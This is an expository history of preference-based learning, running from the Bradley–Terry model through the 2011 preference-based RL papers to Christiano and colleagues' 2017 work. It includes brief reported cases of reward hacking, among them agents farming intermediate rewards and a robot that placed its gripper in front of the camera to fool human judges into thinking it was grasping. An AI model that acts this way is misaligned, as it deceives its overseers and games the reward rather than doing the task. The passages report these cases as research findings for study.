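# Parallel Invention in Learning from Human Preferences, from Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning to DPO

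## What is learning from human preferences, and when has an idea been invented twice?

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training a machine on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, or reads two answers to the same question, and picks one. Enough of these preference comparisons can replace a hand-written definition of success. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude depend heavily on such data.

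The methods grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and its actions together form a written response. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number representing how well it did, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Traditionally, a designer writes the reward function in advance as a formula based on things a computer can measure. This suits games, whose rules already supply a score.

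For other tasks, the formula is hard to find. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city. If a designer rewards only final success, the agent has very little to learn from, because it rarely succeeds at first. Adding rewards for intermediate steps helps, but the agent may then collect those and never finish the job. The survey includes examples of this, and of agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. Language tasks often have nothing to measure. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chat models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. The request has no correct answer, but a reader can still prefer one poem to the other.

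People could instead demonstrate the behaviour they want, but the demonstrations have to be good, and a machine that infers its goal from them struggles to do better than the demonstrator. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that people often do not act the way they would like a machine to act. Comparing takes less skill, because a person can choose between two poems without being able to write either.

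### The Bradley–Terry model

The price is that a comparison carries little information. It shows which item won but not by how much, and different people (or the same person on different days) will choose differently. The Bradley–Terry model copes with both problems by assuming that every item has a hidden score, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

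$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score gap, usually written $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

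That 73% is the probability that one person picks A, which is easy to confuse with the rate at which two people agree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI report that their labellers, the contractors who made the comparisons, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people who each pick A with probability 73% agree only about 61% of the time, since both must pick A or both must pick B. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, the labellers' 72.6% agreement would correspond to a gap of roughly 1.6.

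The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. The model therefore can't represent a stable cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert and colleagues add that preferences drift over time and that a single number obscures the different qualities behind a choice. The particular curve matters less. Replacing the logistic function with one based on the normal distribution gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two usually fit data about equally well. The paper also collects some two dozen arguments that lead to the Bradley–Terry formula, from axioms about rational choice to the rules of playground games. With so many ways to derive it, it is unsurprising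 that the formula was discovered more than once.

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, published it first, in a paper on chess tournaments in which not everyone had played everyone else. Some accounts date the paper to 1928 and others to 1929. He gave each player a strength $u$ and set the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ at $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, which is the formula above with $u_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is player $i$'s score. He estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the actual results most probable, and worked out an iterative algorithm for finding them. His example was the New York tournament of 1924.

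Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model as Zermelo in 1952, with nearly the same algorithm, and did not cite him. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, calls this a rediscovery, and Hamilton and colleagues call it an independent one. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, more cautiously infers from the missing citations that the researchers of the 1950s "may not have known" of Zermelo's paper. The earliest reference to it that he could find in this literature dates from 1955. In 1957 Lester Ford derived part of the result again, apparently unaware of Zermelo or of Bradley and Terry.

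Bradley and Terry, unlike Zermelo, pointed out that the logarithms of the strengths lie on a linear scale, so differences between them are meaningful. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, lists the lack of this insight among the reasons Zermelo's paper went unread. Language-model developers now work on the same logarithmic scale.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

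Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in three stages. Ouyang and colleagues followed these stages to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to carry out instructions.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write these responses and used about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting SFT model is then trained further, while another stays frozen as the reference model that the trained policy should stay close to.

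Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the comparisons. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the comparison adds 0.31 to the total before averaging. A tie adds 0.69, and scoring the preferred response 1 point lower adds 1.31. This is still maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, as in Zermelo's paper. But Zermelo estimated a separate number for each player, so he could not rate a new player. A reward model computes its score from the text, so it can also rate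 responses that nobody has compared.

OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Shuffling all the pairs into one pool made the reward model overfit, so the researchers kept the pairs from each prompt together in training. For labellers whose choices were not in the training data, the reward models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

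In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the natural logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference model. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3 to that average, so its penalty is 2.3β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model,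 which limits how far training can raise the score.

The objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the SFT model because the reward model was trained only on the kind of responses the SFT model writes. On very different text, a high score may be meaningless, and without the penalty the policy would tend to drift towards whatever text the reward model overrates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty preserves variety, since otherwise the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution, but calculating it directly would take too much compute, so developers use reinforcement learning instead.

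Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy produces a batch of actions, and PPO estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. It then raises the probability of the better actions and lowers that of the worse ones, in several small updates on the same batch. Repeated updates on old data can easily overshoot, so PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and clips it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action is 20% more probable than before, or a bad one 20% less, changing its probability further in that direction brings no gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the same method without any limit averaged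 −0.39, largely because it did disastrously on one task. Clipping limits how far each step moves from the most recent policy, though imperfectly, as OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* guide warns. Many small steps can still carry a policy a long way, so a separate KL penalty keeps it near the reference model.

### Independent, concurrent and derived matches

When two groups publish the same step, the match is independent if the later group did not know of the earlier work. It is derived if the later group built on that work, as OpenAI's InstructGPT team did when they took PPO from the 2017 paper and cited it. Many matches in a fast-moving field fall between the two, because both groups read the same papers, see the same gap and fill it at about the same time. These matches are concurrent. Neither group copied the other, but they shared a starting point, so their agreement is less surprising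 than Zermelo's with Bradley and Terry.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that matches of this kind were the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 passage in which he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining. In Brooke's summary of the argument, these single discoveries are multiples that somebody forestalled by publishing first. That claim is hard to refute, because one can always say that other people were working on the same discovery and gave up.

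Classifying a case takes several kinds of evidence, none sufficient alone. Citations are the easiest to check. A citation shows that the authors knew of the earlier work when they finished writing, but not whether they knew of it when they had the idea. A missing citation suggests independence but does not prove it, and supports little more than Glickman's "may not have known". Hamilton and colleagues are similarly cautious about a smaller case, in which two statisticians derived the Bradley–Terry model from a principle of maximum entropy, one in 1986 and the other in 1988. They write that the later author "seems to have been unaware" of the earlier one.

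Authors' own remarks are more direct, since machine-learning papers often label a rival "concurrent work", but the label needs checking against who worked where. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues apply it to a 2021 paper on language assistants by Amanda Askell and others. Askell is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, and a footnote there records that she did her part at OpenAI and had since moved to Anthropic. The two projects may well have run at the same time, but they were connected through her. Shared precursors also weaken a claim of independence. If both papers cite the same predecessor for the main idea, only the last step was found separately.

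The lag of a match is the time between the first public account of a step and the first public match by another group. For the Bradley–Terry model it was 23 or 24 years, depending on the year given for Zermelo's paper. By Glickman's account the subject lay mostly dormant in between, so a long lag is compatible with independence, at least where hardly anyone is reading the literature. In a field whose members follow new papers daily, a lag of years makes derivation much more likely. A lag of a few weeks suggests independence, because it leaves little time to read a paper, run experiments and write up the results.

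The dates are only approximate. Most machine-learning papers first appear as preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and a preprint's date is the day it was posted. The idea and the experiments came earlier, by an interval that varies from group to group and that outsiders seldom know. For example, when Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, they mentioned as concurrent work a paper by Nicolas Heess and others that used a variant of PPO to teach simulated robots to move. Both papers went online in July 2017, but the Heess paper was posted first, so a reader going by posting dates alone would wrongly conclude that the variant came before PPO itself.

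## How did agents learn from human judgement before 2017, and were the 2011–2012 papers independent?

Before researchers asked people to compare two behaviours, they asked them to approve or disapprove of one. In interactive shaping, a person watches an agent act and presses one key for good and another for bad. The name comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of a trick. This signal is easier to collect than to interpret. Up to early 2017, researchers treated it as a reward, a quantity to predict, a label on an action or a measure of improvement, and the agent learns differently in each case.

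### Approval and disapproval

The simplest approach is to use human feedback as the reward, in place of a reward function written by the designer. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues did this with Cobot, a software agent that interacted with users of a text-based virtual world (*Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2006). Users rewarded or punished Cobot's actions, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its behavior to increase the reward. In 2011 Pilarski and colleagues applied the same idea to the controller of a myoelectric prosthesis, an artificial limb that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles.

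However, reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, and people do not give praise with that sum in mind. If they praise a robot for every step towards a door, it can learn to back away and approach again to collect more praise, which is a form of reward hacking.

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, avoided this by treating the signal as something to predict. They assumed that a trainer has already considered where an action will lead before judging it, so the agent need not add up later rewards. It learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that estimates how much approval action $a$ will receive in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version the estimate is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the situation. After each signal $h$ the weights change by

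$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w\cdot f(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the list of features and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the trainer's approval exceeds the prediction, the weights move so that the prediction rises. Silence changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

People also take time to respond. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) used a game in which the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. They spread the credit for each feedback keypress over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

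Their experiments used real trainers, some of whom could not program. Nine people taught agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One earlier program had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The strongest programs of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, and they had learned nothing in the first hundred. Most of the nine trainers gave up by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve their agents further. Nineteen other people taught agents Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their agents beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts, after which it caught up. Human approval therefore produced decent policies quickly, but in Tetris they were far worse than the best ones.

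In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith and colleagues treated each keypress as a label that says whether the action was right, and allowed for mistakes. If a trainer labels actions correctly with probability $C$, and an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

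For a trainer who is right 80% of the time, one net label gives a probability of 80% and two give 94%. The probability is again given by the logistic function, with $\Delta\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$ in place of the Bradley–Terry model's difference of scores. The agent combines this probability with what it has learned from an ordinary reward function, if it has one.

All these readings assume that a given action deserves the same response throughout training. Knox and Stone already doubted it in 2008. They wrote that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose a learning rule that could follow a moving target. MacGlashan and colleagues built the shift into the meaning of the signal in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which they posted in January 2017. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, the amount by which an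 action beats what the agent would do on average:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q$ is the expected total reward after taking the action, and $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the current policy would choose. If turning right is worth 5 and turning left is worth 2, then for an agent that turns right 10% of the time, $V$ is 2.3 and a right turn has an advantage of 2.7. Once the agent turns right 90% of the time, $V$ rises to 4.7 and the advantage falls to 0.3. A trainer who praises a beginner warmly and an expert hardly at all is therefore being consistent. COACH raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to the feedback that action receives, and the team used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

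Several of these projects shared researchers. Peter Stone worked on both Cobot and TAMER, and Charles Isbell on both Cobot and policy shaping. Knox and Stone contrasted TAMER with Cobot in their first paper, so TAMER is a derived step under the definitions given earlier.

### Ranking whole demonstrations

Comparisons entered reinforcement learning separately, through two papers published in September 2011 in the same volume of the proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference held in Athens. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train robot swarms without a simulator, because a swarm consists of many small, cheap robots that differ slightly from one another and are hard to simulate accurately. They relied on an expert's comparisons because demonstrations and hand-written rewards are especially impractical for a swarm, whose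 success depends on the whole group.

The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against all the policies seen so far. The algorithm then learns a utility, a score that agrees with the ranking, and the robot looks for a policy with a higher score to demonstrate next.

To score a demonstration, the algorithm has to describe it in numbers. The policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, but these are a poor guide to behaviour, because a tiny change in one weight can send a robot the other way round an obstacle. Akrour and colleagues instead used the robot's log, which recorded the readings of its eight infrared sensors and the commands to its two motors at every time step. A reading that differed enough from all earlier ones started a new cluster. They described each demonstration by a list $\mu$ of the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. No human had to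 choose the features, which was unusual for the period.

The utility is a weighted sum $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ of these fractions, and the weights solve

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i\succ j}\xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle - \langle w,\mu_j\rangle \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\;\;\xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

Whenever the expert ranked $i$ above $j$, the score of $i$ should exceed that of $j$ by at least 1. $\xi_{ij}$ is the shortfall, and $C$ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised relative to large weights. This is margin-based ranking, a standard tool that the authors took from work on search and ranking. Like the Bradley–Terry loss of a modern reward model, its penalty depends on the difference between the two scores. The margin penalty is 0 when $i$ leads by 1, 1 for a tie and 2 when $i$ trails by 1, while the corresponding Bradley–Terry losses are 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31.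 The margin version has no probabilities, so it does not model how often an expert will choose inconsistently.

In the maze experiment, the robot searched for a better policy by trying seven random variations of its network in each of ten rounds. It kept the one with the highest estimated utility plus a bonus for behaving unlike anything already shown. Without the bonus, the robot would have no reason to explore, because a cluster it has never visited has a weight of zero.

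Akrour and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator for reproducibility, with a fixed rule in place of the expert. In the maze, the rule ranked a policy higher if it came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's preferences directly, without learning a utility. On a task in which two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the gain was about tenfold. The advantage disappeared when the algorithm learned the utility from the network's weights instead of the log. In the maze, the expert had to watch only 39 demonstrations, but the robot made 70 trial runs for each one, more than 2,500 in total.

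### Ranking actions within a state

In the other Athens paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) made the opposite assumption, that a simulator is available. Earlier researchers had trained a reinforcement learner to choose chemotherapy doses for simulated patients, which required them to assign a number to a patient's death, and they chose −60. Cheng and colleagues thought any such number arbitrary, and wanted an algorithm that required only a judgement of which of two outcomes was better.

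They modified an existing method called approximate policy iteration. It samples states and, in each one, simulates every available action, following the current policy afterwards. These simulated continuations are called roll-outs. If one action turns out significantly better than all the others, the state and that action become a training example. A classifier trained on these examples to predict the best action becomes the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

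This wastes a lot of simulation. If two actions are equally good and both far better than a third, there is no single winner and the method discards the state. Cheng and colleagues kept every pair of actions with a clear difference, including pairs in which neither was the best. They replaced the classifier with a label ranker, which ranks all the actions for a given state. Their ranker used one small model for each pair of actions, trained to predict which of the two is better. Each model votes for an action, and the one with the most votes is chosen.

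They tested this on Mountain Car and on balancing a pole, dividing the controls into 3, 5, 9 or 17 possible actions. A single action stood out less often as the number of actions grew. The older method's success rate fell as actions were added, while the new one's stayed roughly constant. The longer journal version, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), traces this to how many of the sampled states each method could use. On pole balancing, the old method could use 59% with three actions and only 27% with nine, while the new one could use 74% and 78%. In both tasks the preferences came from comparing numerical rewards in the simulator, so these results show that learning from rankings makes efficient use of simulation, but they don't test learning from people.

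The chemotherapy test was closer to the problem that motivated the paper. A simulated patient has a tumour size and a toxicity level, and each month for six months the policy picks one of four doses. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. Cheng and colleagues preferred one course of treatment to another if the patient survived only the first. If the patient survived both, they preferred the one that was at least as good on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. If each course was better on one measure, they left the two unranked. They trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200. No random mixture of constant doses could match the learned policy on both measures, and in the journal version its death rate was significantly lower than that of the constant and random policies.

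| | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Cheng and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | Whole demonstrations of a policy | Actions in one state, judged by their roll-outs |
| Source of the preferences in tests | A rule standing in for an expert | Rewards or outcomes in a simulator |
| What the algorithm learns | A linear utility for policies | A ranking of actions for each state |
| How it learns | Margin-based ranking | One model per pair of actions, then a vote |
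| How it finds the next policy | Random variation, filtered by utility | Take the top-ranked action in each state |
| Simulator | Meant to do without | Essential |
| Test problems | Grid world, maze, two-robot exploration | Pole balancing, Mountain Car, chemotherapy |

Akrour's method is closer to present-day RLHF than Cheng's because it fits a score to comparisons of complete behaviours, then uses that score to improve the policy. Cheng's method never produces a score for a behaviour.

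### The work of 2012 and after

Fürnkranz and colleagues also used the journal version to give the approach a theory. Preferences between individual runs don't directly establish which of two policies is better, because each policy produces many different runs, and some runs may be incomparable. They therefore compared policies using stochastic dominance. Suppose that a treatment can end badly, fairly or well. A policy with chances of 10%, 30% and 60% dominates one with 30%, 40% and 30%, because it is more likely to end at least fairly (90% against 70%) and more likely to end well (60% against 30%). They extended this to outcomes that cannot all be put in one order. A drawback is that there may be no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy dominates.

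The Paris group worked on the expert's time. Their 2011 method chose what to demonstrate next by a rule of thumb. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a calculation of which demonstration would be most useful to show. A handful of rankings leaves many utilities possible. For a candidate run $u$, with $u^*$ the best run so far, they defined

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\langle w,u^*\rangle)\big]$$

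where the average is over all weights $w$ that agree with the rankings given so far. A run that is slightly better under every possible utility gains little. A run that might be much better gains a lot, even if it may also turn out worse, because in that case the expert simply keeps the old one. The exact average is intractable, so the algorithm solves the ranking problem twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if not, and weights the two results by a rough estimate of how likely each answer is.

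The expert now compared each run only with the previous best, so each comparison gave one bit of information. On both Mountain Car and the chemotherapy problem, APRIL needed 15 iterations to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of inferring a reward from an expert's demonstration. That method found the best policy after two iterations on chemotherapy and seven on Mountain Car. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a couple of dozen rankings can be enough, though here too a rule that made no mistakes replaced the expert.

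Two other groups published on preferences in 2012. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed an expert short runs of two policies starting from the same state. They assumed the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run that looks more like it. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and selects pairs of runs that should narrow it down. On four benchmark problems, this took substantially fewer queries than choosing pairs at random. Short runs have an advantage over whole demonstrations because a preference between them points to a smaller stretch of behaviour.

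Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami came from speech research. In *Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Dialog Control*, they converted people's ratings of conversations into pairwise preferences, then estimated a reward function from these to train a dialogue system. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats all its example conversations as equally good and cannot use the ratings. OpenAI used the same basic approach for InstructGPT ten years later, although the earlier system chose among types of dialogue move and did not write free text.

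The simulated experts in the Akrour group's earlier work never made mistakes. *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, allowed for experts who err or lose interest. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the same three authors moved from simulation to a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In 2014, they and Souplet generalised the approach as *Programming by Feedback*. The computer proposes pairs of solutions, the user picks one from each, and the program estimates both what the user wants and how reliable the user's choices are. It solved some standard problems after a handful of interactions.

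### Were the 2011 papers independent?

The strongest evidence that the two papers were independent is in the papers themselves. Neither cites the other, and their reference lists, with 29 and 17 entries, have no item in common, so the papers are unlikely to have been merely concurrent rather than independent. They also start from opposite assumptions about simulators and solve different learning problems. Both appeared in the same conference volume, so neither group could have read the other's published paper before submitting its own.

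Fürnkranz and colleagues submitted the journal version on 7 November 2011, two months after the conference. In the published version, they call Akrour's framework "quite similar to ours" and devote a subsection to the comparison. They say in a footnote that they assume the expert sees representative runs of each policy, because the description left this unclear. This suggests that they had not discussed the project with Akrour and colleagues.

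That phrase about similarity deserves limited weight, because the same article says almost the same of a 2009 doctoral thesis by Francis Maes, who had already learned policies by ranking actions, though for a different purpose and with numerical costs. It also cites 2005 work by Maclin and colleagues, who let users advise a learner by saying which action they preferred. Akrour's group cited Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, who had asked people to rank computer-generated images and fitted a utility to the answers using a model related to Thurstone–Mosteller. The general idea of learning a utility from choices was therefore known before 2011. The two groups drew on different branches of learning to rank. Only Akrour and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, which the German group first discussed in the journal version.

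Both groups used a chemotherapy simulation, but Akrour's group took it from Cheng's after reading their work. It was not in Akrour's 2011 paper and first appears in *APRIL*, where Akrour and colleagues state that they follow the setting of Cheng's paper, but with a longer treatment, continuous doses and added noise. The shared test is therefore evidence of contact after the conference. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the problem to avoid trading tumour size against toxicity, but Akrour's simulated expert did trade them, preferring the treatment with the smaller sum of the two.

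By August 2012 the two groups were probably also in personal contact. The Paris group presented *Direct Value Learning* (2012) at a workshop on preference learning in Montpellier, and the catalogue record also lists Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, apparently as editors of the proceedings. Akrour later spent more than six years at TU Darmstadt, Fürnkranz's university at the time of the 2011 paper. According to the career summary in his *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024), he worked there with Jan Peters and Gerhard Neumann on other topics. Neumann co-wrote *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth.

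On the available evidence, the 2011 papers were therefore independent, though they shared aims more than algorithms, and the two groups may have talked without mentioning it in print. From 2012 the two groups were borrowing from each other's work. It is harder to tell whether Wilson's and Sugiyama's papers were independent. They came out about a year or more after the Athens conference, so Wilson and Sugiyama had time to read the earlier papers, but the timing doesn't show that they used them.

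The two groups were much less connected to the researchers working on shaping. The two 2011 papers, the journal version and *APRIL* all deal with agents that learn without a programmed reward, but none of them cites Cobot or TAMER, even though TAMER had been in print since 2008.

### Why the methods stayed small

All of this work depended on compact descriptions of the task. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent saw the board as 22 numbers, such as column heights and the number of holes, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand. A pole, a car in a valley and a simulated patient can each be described with only two. A linear score is adequate when someone has already found the right features, but nobody knew how to list the features of a good conversation or a graceful movement. Akrour's sensor clusters removed the need to design features by hand, but the method still needed a compact description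 because the number of clusters grows exponentially as one makes them finer. Akrour and colleagues named this as the main weakness of their method.

Label ranking was hard to scale because it needed a separate model for every pair of actions, which means 3 models for three actions and 136 for seventeen. A language model that chooses each word fragment from a list of 50,000 would need 1.25 billion. The German method also had to return to the same state repeatedly to try each action, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot or a human conversation partner.

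Feedback was scarce too. A ranking of two long demonstrations does not show which part the expert liked, a problem that Akrour's group raised in both 2011 and 2012 but left for later. The shaping researchers worked with real trainers, but the main preference experiments of 2011 and 2012 used rules or simulators that could answer instantly and indefinitely. These experiments could show that a small problem needed few comparisons, but not whether people would supply enough good comparisons for a large one. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues and, separately, Deep TAMER replaced the hand-built features with deep neural networks.

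## What did the 2017 work add, and how soon was it matched?

By 2017 deep neural networks could learn to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, provided the game supplied a score. In June of that year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the score with people's comparisons of behaviour. The team, three researchers at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner.

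### The method

Three processes run side by side, and none waits for the others to finish:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system cuts the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the agent starts using the updated version.

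The agent needs a reward at every step, but the person gives only one answer about a whole pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards within each clip and applied the Bradley–Terry model to the totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A}\hat r(o_t,a_t)\;-\;\sum_{t\in B}\hat r(o_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observes and does at step $t$, $\hat r$ is the reward model's output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If each of the 25 steps in clip A scores 0.1 more than the matching step in clip B, the totals differ by 2.5, which gives A a 92% chance of being chosen. Similar moments appear in many clips, so with enough comparisons the network can learn which moments people liked.

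People also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, choosing the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, so a few mistakes can distort the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. The less likely answer then always has a probability of at least 5%, so the same mistake adds only about 3.

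Christiano et al. trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the human answers, and averaged their outputs. To choose each pair to show people, the system drew about ten candidates, had each network predict the answer, and picked the pair on which the predictions varied most.

The reward keeps changing while the agent learns, so the team preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which had already worked on other problems with changing rewards. The team used A2C for the games and trust region policy optimization, the forerunner of PPO, for the robots.

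### Results on robots and games

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also credited behaviour that usually leads to reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors were told to prefer an upright Ant, which turned out to help training.

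These results from human feedback rest on less evidence than the simulated ones. Each comes from a single run, and on two of the eight tasks an author gave the feedback. The contractors' instructions specified what to look for, such as how far the robot's centre moved to the right. The robot experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already defined.

Atari was harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. With the program's answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert. It never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers were usually about as good as the program's or slightly worse, and on Q\*bert the agent trained by people could not finish the first level. The human-trained agent beat the ordinary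 learner on the driving game Enduro, because overtaking is difficult to learn by trial and error and people rewarded any progress towards it. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly about the failures than the paper had, saying that on a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all".

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward function, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took the researchers two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and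 an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. According to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for all three behaviours, although Leike and colleagues list the backflip among the things a non-expert could teach.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Performance fell sharply when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Its behaviour had moved away from anything people had judged, so the reward model's predictions were unreliable. Choosing comparisons by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. On the robot tasks, clips worked much better than single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that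 people could judge without first having to work out what was happening.

Continuous feedback doesn't help if the person giving it can't see what is happening. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

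### What was old and what was new

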